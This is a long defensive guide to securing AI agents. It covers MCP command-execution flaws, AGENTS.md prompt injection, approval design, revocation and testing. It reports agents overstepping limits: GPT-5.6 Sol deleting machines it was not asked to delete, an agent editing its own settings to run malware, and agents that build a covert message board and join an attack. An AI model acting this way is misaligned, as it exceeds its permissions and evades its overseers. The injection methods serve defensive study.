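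The system card also warned that the model could be careless with destructive actions and tended to assume "that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", which is the opposite of default deny. In one internal case, a user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. Some unsaved work may have been lost.

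OpenAI found that serious cases like this were still rare but more common than with GPT-5.5, and it advised users to supervise the model, especially during long coding tasks. Shumer noticed the deletion and stopped it, but a computer can delete thousands of files before a person reacts.

In July OpenAI promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings and additional safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August Codex verified the target of every deletion command before running it, and that users could no longer turn on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME and gave its models more safety training.

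Of these changes, the check on targets protects most directly against a wrong path, because it doesn't depend on the model being careful. Like other command filters, it may still miss a program that deletes files without using a recognizable deletion command.

### Containing honest mistakes

None of these three users reported an attacker. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have stopped the command with the wrong path from reaching the home directory, just as it would have if a malicious document had supplied the path. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) found that none of the deletions users had reported by then happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts on. Lemos's database would have been harder to protect, because the sandbox would have had to block the connection or withhold the database password.

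Other companies' agents make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude deleted the directory because of a collision between variables. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged case in Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes it to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. A sandbox therefore has to check where a path actually leads.

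Users turn off sandboxes that get in the way. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user wrote that Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, so the user had switched to full access. About 240 GB of files then disappeared. A company that wants its developers to keep the sandbox on has to make sure ordinary work succeeds inside it.

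Backups are also needed when an agent runs in a sandbox. Another report in the same thread says that the contents of a Mac's Documents folder vanished on 22 September 2026, even though Codex's sandbox was limited to one folder inside Documents. The session log contained no command that deleted the missing files, so Codex may not have been the cause. Backups would have helped whatever the cause, provided the agent's account couldn't delete them.

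Agents can also avoid permanent deletion for most tasks. *The blast radius principle* (2026) recommends listing the exact files and moving them somewhere recoverable. The safest way is to use a narrow tool that accepts only files inside the project and moves them to a folder the agent can't empty.

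## Protecting settings and approvals from the agent

A sandbox works only while its settings stay as the operator left them. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex: a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask the user. Because both are settings, an agent that can change them can loosen both layers, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent.

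Most of the support desk's checks also depend on data that a program reads before making a decision, such as the list of accounts that may receive refunds, the allowlist for shell commands and the list of tool servers. If an agent can change that data, it can remove a check and then make the forbidden call.

### Settings that start programs

Some settings are more dangerous than this, because software runs whatever they contain. With MCP's stdio transport, for example, the client's settings have to include the command that starts the tool server. The entry for a local ticket server might look like this:

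```json
{"tickets": {"command": "python",
             "args": ["/opt/desk/ticket_server.py"]}}
```

The client starts this program with its own privileges, then tries to exchange MCP messages with it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the program isn't a tool server, the client reports an error only after the command has run. The command runs even if the model never calls a tool. The protocol's maintainers wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, as quoted by the security company Cantina.

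This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the entry. According to Cantina, an attack needs a product that accepts a command in its settings, a way for untrusted input to reach that command, and a client with enough privileges to do damage. That input can come from a web form, a model's output or a file that the agent can edit.

In April 2026 OX Security disclosed that many agent products met all three conditions. Most had a page or an interface for adding tool servers, and they ran whatever command someone entered there. OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported the problem to more than 30 projects and companies. The products differed in whom they let add a server:

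| Product | Who could supply a command | Status in OX's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain-ChatChat | Anyone who could reach its management page | No fix listed |
| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach its web interface | No fix listed |
| LangFlow | Anyone, because it gave every visitor a session token | No fix listed |
| Bisheng | Any logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Patched |

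Requiring a login reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't fix the flaw. Someone with a stolen LiteLLM account could still have taken over the server, even though the account was only meant to let its owner use the product.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also describes how DocsGPT and Letta tried to limit the danger by offering only network connections on their web pages. Their servers still accepted requests for local connections. The researchers intercepted a request after it left the browser and edited it, and the server ran their command. The servers should have refused local connections, because a user controls everything the browser sends.

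Flowise, a tool for building agents, accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. One permitted program had an option for running other commands, so an attacker could bypass the restriction in a single step. OX groups this flaw with others under a heading that labels them unauthenticated, but doesn't specify in the Flowise entry whether an attacker would need an account.

According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), the security company Wiz set up decoys and recorded real attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including command execution and credential theft.

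### The dispute over MCP's design

OX Security attributes the problem to a design flaw in MCP's official development kits, which pass commands to the operating system without checking them. It suggested that developers list the allowed commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, the kits could require developers to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands may run.

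Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". It holds developers responsible for cleaning the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise states that a malicious local server already has code execution "by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox. Other maintainers rejected OX's reports for similar reasons, or because their products ran the commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that attackers could still use the machine for their own computing.

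Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to start programs, and a development kit can't determine whether a command came from the developer or a stranger. The headline figures from OX, which sells a product that looks for this problem, are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. These are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could take over, since that depends on whether untrusted input reaches the command.

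However, so many teams made the same mistake that the design probably encourages it. A warning flag wouldn't have stopped a developer who wanted users to add their own servers, but it would have given reviewers something to search for. Flowise's list of allowed commands covered only the program's name, but a list that covered the whole command, including its arguments, would have prevented most of these flaws.

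A company can fix this without waiting for a change to MCP. Cantina recommends a catalogue of approved servers. The user picks a server by name and the platform looks up the command, so only the team that maintains the catalogue needs to enter commands.

### Agents that edit their own settings

A catalogue doesn't help if the agent can write to the file where the client keeps its list of servers. OX found this problem in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Instructions in a malicious web page that the agent read could make it add a tool server to Windsurf's settings, and Windsurf would immediately run the server's command. The user didn't have to approve anything after the original request.

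Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked the user at least once before such a change, so their developers didn't consider it a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains. Cursor had already published an advisory about a related flaw, which Cantina says it fixed by stopping the agent from writing to these files without approval.

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires MCP clients that install a local server with one click to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for explicit approval. The rule doesn't cover an agent that edits the settings file directly, and Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning.

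### Instruction files

Coding agents also read instruction files when they start. The most common is AGENTS.md, a plain text file in which developers explain how a project works, such as how to run its tests. Codex and Cursor use it, and Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md. One planted file can therefore affect agents from several companies.

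Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes an AGENTS.md file planted in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction that led a coding agent to try to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever sells monitoring software for agents, and that software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever showed that a website can save such a file without a click. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first.

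Forever then tested the attacker's instruction file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a tool server to its own settings, and the command for starting that server installed the package. Those settings apply to every project on the computer, so later Codex sessions would run the command too.

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, quotes the researchers as writing, "In our testing, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts." Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package ran only once. The user had to start Codex in the Downloads folder and give it a task, and Codex had to trust the folder already, which it does once someone has worked there. Under those conditions, the model's judgment offered little protection. Markovic notes that Codex refuses a short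 request to install a package, whereas the planted file was long and dull.

The researchers wrote a separate file for Claude Code that was meant to send the user's login token to an attacker's server. It worked about half the time. The researchers found Claude harder to fool, but the percentages don't show how much safer one agent is than the other because the two attacks were different.

About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so that could mean as few as one employee at each.

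Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as intended. That seems too pessimistic, since an agent has to read project instructions but doesn't need the ability to add a tool server to its own settings. If the settings file had been read-only, this attack would have failed at its first step.

Keeping agents out of the Downloads folder is sensible but not enough. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex combines instruction files from the user's settings folder, the top of the project and the folders below it. A software package can write one of these files while it installs, after the developer has already checked the project. NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact version of every package and watching AGENTS.md for unexpected changes. A team can also require a colleague to review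 any change to the file, as with code.

### What an approval should cover

When software asks a person before a risky action, the approval becomes another setting that later checks rely on. At the support desk, if the payments server records only that employee 17 approved a refund above $50, a hijacked billing subagent can use the approval for a different refund. A safer record would contain the whole call:

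```json
{"approver": "employee-17",
 "server": "https://payments.shop.example/mcp",
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"charge": "ch_2301", "amount": 60.00,
               "destination": "acct_5520"},
 "tool_version": "fingerprint of the tool's definition",
 "expires": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
 "uses": 1}
```

The payments server compares this record with the call just before it pays. Checking the arguments prevents the subagent from changing the amount or the account, and checking the expiry time prevents it from using the approval later, when the shop may no longer owe the customer money. The server must also mark the approval as used in the same step as the comparison, or two identical calls that arrive together could both succeed.

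The employee should see these values exactly as they appear in the call, not in a model's summary, because a hijacked model could describe a $600 refund as a $60 one.

Approving a shell command is harder, because the command may run a file that changes after the approval and before the command runs. Software can record a fingerprint of that file as well, but the file may use other files that the fingerprint doesn't cover, so the command should still run in a sandbox.

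Many products also offer broader approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. A session-wide approval for `issue_refund` would not specify the charge, the amount or the destination, which are the details that matter. Session-wide approval makes more sense for actions that do little harm whatever their arguments, such as reading the project's own files.

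According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. If a user refuses a refund, the billing subagent might split it into smaller ones that need no approval. The payments server should therefore record the refusal against the charge, so that any later refund on that charge needs a person's approval.

### Tools that change after approval

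An approval can also become useless if the tool later changes. A tool server sends the client a list of its tools and can send a different list later. For example, someone might approve a harmless tool that looks up delivery addresses, and the tool's owner might then rewrite its description to include instructions for the model. Security engineers call this a rug pull. In *MCP Security Best Practices*, Webb considers MCP a bigger attack surface than a traditional API because the model reads the tools' descriptions and calls the tools with real credentials.

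The list of tools can change during a session. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack in which someone who has obtained a session's identifier triggers a message that the list has changed. The client could then have tools its user doesn't know about.

The client can detect such changes by pinning each definition, which means storing a fingerprint of it at the time of approval:

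fingerprint = SHA-256(name, description, schema)

If a new fingerprint doesn't match the stored one, the client blocks the tool until someone reviews the difference. This also catches legitimate changes that make an old rule incomplete. When the shop added a destination to its refund tool, this check would have blocked the tool until someone decided which destinations to allow.

A pin covers only the tool definitions a server reports, so the owner of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing the fingerprint. For a local server, a company can also pin the package version, and Cantina advises against start commands that download the latest version each time. According to the Model Context Protocol, MCP's security group is working on ways to verify that a server is genuine before a client uses it. Until those exist, a company should give a remote server only data and credentials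 it would trust the owner with.

### How carefully people read prompts

Even an exact approval is of little use if people click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an early Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

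These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the developer site Hyrax, people in that test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a later study of developers who work with coding agents, offers a hypothesis that fits this decline: people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

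Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action is safe to run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic benefits commercially from this result because auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, but the gap is large enough that a classifier is probably still a better default than frequent prompts. It can't replace fixed limits on what the agent can reach, though. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker who can try many versions needs only one to succeed.

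People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully. Some of those rejections must be disagreements about how to do the work, but even then users have to read the plan to disagree with it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, let low-risk actions proceed automatically, and ask only about risky ones.

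The support desk's $50 rule already works this way. An employee who sees three refund requests a day can check each against the ticket. If the company lowered the limit to $5, the employee would see far more requests and might not check any of them properly.

### A procedure for changes

The support desk could combine these protections into a routine that applies whenever a person or an agent tries to change what the agents may do.

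1. **Keep settings out of the agents' reach.** List every file that affects a check or starts a program, including instruction files and the lists of tool servers. A separate account should own these files, and the agents' accounts should only be able to read them. If an agent has to run under a developer's own account, its sandbox must make the files read-only.

2. **Pin what people have approved.** Store a fingerprint of each tool definition, each instruction file and each command that starts a server, along with the exact version of each package. Keep the fingerprints where the agents can't write, since an agent that could update a fingerprint could also approve its own change.

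3. **Require a new approval after any change.** When a fingerprint no longer matches, block the tool, cancel any outstanding approvals for it and show a reviewer the old and new versions side by side. Frequent updates could tire reviewers just as prompts do, so it helps to install routine updates together, perhaps once a week, and to make exceptions only for urgent security fixes.

4. **Review new tool servers separately.** An employee in the middle of a ticket has every reason to click "approve" and get on with the work. A request for a new server should go to someone else, who checks its owner, its start command, the credentials it needs and which agents would be able to call it. The reviewer then adds it to the catalogue, and no agent can connect to it before that.

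## Testing the checks and tracing what happened

The support desk now has checks on logins, subagents, refunds, commands and settings, and any of them could be missing or broken. Two of ByteDance's tool servers never used the authentication code they came with, so reading the code isn't enough. Testers have to make the calls that each check should refuse. They should do this on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a stand-in for the bank, and start with the cheapest tests:

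1. Call each service with no credential, an expired one and one meant for another service.
2. Replace each model with a script that writes forbidden calls.
3. Have the script try every way of starting and controlling other agents.
4. Revoke a credential in the middle of a task and time how long it still works.
5. Run the real models on ordinary and malicious tasks.

### Calls with the wrong credential

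For the payments server, the first test needs five calls that are identical except for the credential:

| Credential | Correct result | What the opposite result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Anyone who can connect can make refunds |
| Expired token | Refuse | A stolen token works indefinitely |
| Valid token for the ticket server | Refuse | Any server that receives a token can use it here |
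| Token derived from a cancelled one | Refuse | Cancelling an agent's token doesn't stop its subagents |
| Valid token for the payments server | Allow | The four refusals may have had some other cause |

The test in the first row takes minutes, and two in five of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found would fail it. Testers should repeat the calls from every machine in the system and send some directly to the server's own address to check whether callers can bypass the gateway.

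They should also send harmless requests, such as one for the list of tools. The Model Context Protocol requires a server that uses MCP authorization to validate the token before it processes a request, and the server must not return data to unauthorized parties. For local servers that use stdio, the equivalent test is trying to read the servers' credentials from the other agents' accounts.

An error message doesn't prove that the credential caused the refusal. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, according to its list of changes. An old test script that still sends them might get an error even from a server with no authentication. The valid call in the last row would expose this mistake, because it would fail too.

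### A script in place of the model

The second test replaces the model with a short script that produces the model's output, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. For the billing subagent, the script could request a refund to account 7716, a refund on another customer's charge, and a $600 refund after the employee has approved $60. As in the spawn table, the test should include both permitted and forbidden calls.

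A script tests these checks more reliably than a real model asked to misbehave, because it sends the forbidden call every time and sends the same one again after a repair. A real model usually declines, so the call never reaches the checks. Muruaga cites a public contest in which attackers got all 13 frontier models to comply, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If a model complies 0.5% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts produce no forbidden call. The testers would then record 100 safe results even if the payments server had no checks.

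Testers should also run the script once with the check turned off, to confirm that the call would do harm. Some of the attacks that Muruaga inserted failed without any defence, because the data they needed wasn't available yet. One kind, which tried to remove a user from a Slack workspace, never succeeded, so blocking it would not have shown that the defence worked.

Scripts can also test approvals and stop buttons. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks this way, five of which can ask a person for approval before an action runs. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work. Suppose the coordinator's model writes two calls at once, a $60 refund that needs approval and a message telling the customer the money is on its way. The message could go out before the employee decides, and rejecting the refund wouldn't recall it.

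Khan then ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for a later step did. For the support desk, the simplest fix is to send the message only after the payments server confirms the refund.

For the third test, the script should request every combination in the spawn table and try to control agents it didn't start. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes how one subagent can terminate a sibling mid-task if the framework doesn't check for permission. Here the diagnostics subagent would try to stop the billing subagent, and the testers would check that the refund still finishes.

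### What live models add

Scripts can't show how often a model would write a dangerous call. Khan measured this for the pattern above, in which a call that needs approval appears alongside another call. GPT-4o wrote it in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. In 1,200 runs of live models inside unmodified frameworks, the models wrote the pattern in 215, and an action went through during the approval pause in all 215.

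The rate also depended on the provider hosting the model. Llama 3.3 70B almost never wrote the pattern through one provider but did so in 8% of usable runs through another, where the rate on one cleanup task was 90%. A company should therefore test through the provider it will use. Khan wrote these tasks to make the pattern possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so a company could use a faulty framework for a long time without noticing.

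Live models also do things that a tester wouldn't think to script. Llama invented tool names on the hardest tasks, so the software has to refuse unknown tools safely. Testers also need a live model to find out whether agents still finish ordinary work under the new rules, and whether they retry, give up or look for another route after a refusal.

### Timing a revocation

For the fourth test, a script makes one small refund a second on test charges while someone revokes its credential. The test measures the time between the revocation and the last refund that the stand-in bank records. The company should decide beforehand how long a delay is acceptable. The test should also include a refund already waiting in a queue when the credential is revoked.

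The bank's record matters because earlier signs of success can be misleading. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's software queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. That system stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the credential.
6. No further effects occur.

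Researchers built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, then blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways still let through 112 of 225 calls. This share follows from how they divided the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

Liu and colleagues also revoked access while a live agent was working. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation notice reached the receiver but went no further, 344 later calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or a database.

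If a server never receives the notice, only the token's expiry stops the calls. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of unauthorized operations as

operations = calls per second × token lifetime in seconds.

A hijacked billing subagent that makes two calls a second could make 600 before its five-minute token expires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation along chains of such tokens "largely unsolved" and suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. With a single-use token, like the support desk's refund token, the subagent could make only one call.

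The payments server could instead check each token with the authorization server before it acts. This delays every call, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay as acceptable in most cases. In one of the paper's designs, revocation takes longer as the delegation chain gets deeper, so the drill should include the lowest subagent.

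### Reading the results

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no failures | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
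| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first two rows match the sizes of ScopeGate's tests, which had 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model and 48 prepared bypasses. Even these modest limits give ScopeGate too much credit, because the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the same mix of calls that the system will face. The tests didn't meet those assumptions, since the attacking model learned from each refusal and a person chose the 48 bypasses.

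Repeating a test adds little when the check is ordinary software. If a payments server refuses a refund to account 7716 once, it will refuse the same call 99 more times under the same conditions, and the tester has still tried only one case. The number of different kinds of forbidden call tried is a better measure of coverage. Repetition is useful for testing live models and for finding faults that depend on timing, such as those that appear when two identical refunds arrive together.

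None of these limits holds against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of bad calls. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

An attacker who learns from refusals will probably do better than that, and can keep using whichever call worked. A low failure rate therefore helps against accidents but much less against a persistent attacker.

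Running a large number of tests can also be uninformative. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens, all random or altered. A random guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching a sound 256-bit signature, so no feasible number of guesses would find a match. One forged token is enough to discover that a server doesn't check signatures at all, and altered tokens may expose errors in the code that reads them. A more likely mistake is accepting a token that has a genuine signature but should still be refused. Dantuluri and Sundi tested two such tokens separately, an expired one and one derived from a revoked token, and these tests are more informative than the 200,000 rejections.

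### What to record for each call

When a check fails in real use, the company needs to find out which agent did what, and for whom. tianpan.co's *The Subagent That Inherited a System Prompt It Should Not Have Seen* describes a common obstacle: frameworks often record a subagent's call under its parent's identity. A refund by the billing subagent would then look like the coordinator's work. A more useful entry would be:

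```json
{"time": "2026-12-05T10:03:12Z",
 "user": "employee-17",
 "task": "ticket-4182",
 "chain": ["coordinator/run-81", "billing-subagent/run-214"],
 "credential": "token-9f3c",
 "grant_version": 6,
 "server": "https://payments.shop.example/mcp",
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"charge": "ch_2207", "amount": 38.00,
               "destination": "acct_7716"},
 "operation": "refund-5512",
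 "decision": "allow",
 "rules_version": 12,
 "previous": "hash of the entry before this one"}
```

The chain identifies the specific run of each agent, since 40 billing subagents may be working at once. The credential field holds a label instead of the token, because anyone who could read the log could use a token stored there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the version of the grant, so that investigators can check whether someone had already revoked it. It also recommends an identifier that stays the same across retries, which here is the idempotency key in the operation field.

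The payments server should write the log entry to a store that the agents' accounts can't change, because a hijacked agent could write a false entry. It should write the entry before the refund goes ahead and a second one to record the outcome, since permission to make a refund doesn't prove that the bank paid it. The server should also log refusals, because a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

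The last field in each entry is a hash of the previous entry, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. Muruaga points out that someone could still delete the newest entries without breaking the chain. Copying the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes would reveal that too.

### Tracing a wrong refund

Suppose the customer writes on Monday that her $38 never arrived. An investigator searches the log for charge ch_2207 and finds the entry above, then follows the task and the chain back through the records of the other servers:

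| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:04 | Employee 17 selects ticket 4182 |
| 10:00:09 | The coordinator reads the ticket, which contains the number of account 7716 |
| 10:01:30 | The coordinator hands the refund to billing run 214 and includes that account |
| 10:01:31 | The authorization server issues a token for one refund of up to $38 on ch_2207 |
| 10:03:12 | The payments server allows the refund under version 12 of its rules |
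| 10:03:13 | The bank confirms the payment |

The employee chose a real ticket, and nothing here suggests a stolen token. The charge and the amount were right, but the account number came from the ticket's text, and version 12 of the rules didn't restrict the destination account. The cause was therefore a missing authorization rule on the payments server, which should compare the destination account with the customer's record. If the log had contained only the employee's name and the amount, the company might have blamed the employee.

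The investigator should next search for every other refund that version 12 allowed to an account outside the customer's record, and for every agent that read the same ticket. The log can't show who wrote the text, so the investigator has to get that from the ticket server's records. The log also can't show how much the text influenced the model.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically traces which agents have read a faulty output. In a trial with three coding agents, the system marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as suspect because of three pieces of outdated text. It records what an agent has read, whether or not the agent used it, so a trace like this produces a list of things to check.

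### What to revoke first

If an agent may still be under an attacker's control, the company should first revoke the grant that the agent's other credentials come from. At the support desk, this is the coordinator's grant for ticket 4182. While that grant is active, the coordinator could obtain new tokens as fast as someone cancelled the old ones. The company should then make the payments server refuse every call that depends on the grant, because tokens already issued may still work. If money is already leaving, it should block these calls before revoking the grant.

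Blocking the grant is better than blocking the billing subagent altogether, because other billing subagents may be working properly for other employees. The company should block more widely if the attacker could have read a shared key, and should replace every long-lived key that the agent's account could access.

Restarting the agent does much less. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that when a process ends, this shows only that one process has ended. Its child processes may still be running, and its tokens remain valid until they expire or someone cancels them. Queued messages, timers and scheduled jobs may also trigger actions later. In their small tests, an already scheduled action still went through after a cancellation, and also after the system retired the grant without blocking it at the server, but doing both stopped it.

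A framework's stop button may not stop the work. Zhan and colleagues compared the controls in seven frameworks and protocols and found that under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Khan observed tools that finished their action after the caller had received confirmation of the cancellation. In LangGraph, a restart can also repeat an action, because an interrupted step runs again from the beginning. If that step included a refund, the payments server needs the idempotency key to detect the repeat.

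Other agents may also have read the hijacked agent's output. In a smart-home test, Zhan and colleagues blocked a faulty schedule after an assistant had read it, and 13 wrong lamp commands still went out, as many as with no response. Their system stopped all 13 by pausing everything that had used the schedule, while unrelated devices kept working. But in a test of the system with 63 agents, records reached the central log tens of seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful actions after the alarm. A direct block at the payments server doesn't depend on the central log.

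Restarting agents with the same access is dangerous, as a real incident in July 2026 showed. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents used shared credentials for a package repository to exchange messages during security tests. OpenAI halted the tests and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The support desk should therefore restart its agents only with new credentials, and only after someone has removed the harmful text from tickets and memory and added the missing check.

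Revocation can't recover information that has already left. If the agent sent a password to a customer, the company has to change the password.

### When to repeat the tests

Most of these tests are scripts, so the company can run them automatically before each release. Some changes call for particular tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool, or a new argument | Forbidden calls to that tool, and combinations with existing tools |
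| New model or model provider | Live-model tests |
| New framework version | Scripted calls, spawning, approval pauses and cancellation |
| New protocol revision | Wrong credentials and revocation, with updated scripts |

Khan found that in several frameworks, the same tool stopped properly when cancelled in one mode but finished its action after cancellation in another. A developer who switched modes to make the tool faster could therefore break cancellation without changing the code that handles it.

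A protocol revision may also require new tests. For the issuer check added to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in July 2026, testers should send a login response with the wrong issuer and confirm that the client rejects it. MCP's maintainers now require a conformance test, which checks whether software follows the specification, before certain changes become final. According to the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a September talk introduced a hosted version of conformance testing for clients and servers already in use. Software that passes would still need the no-credential test, because authorization is optional in MCP.
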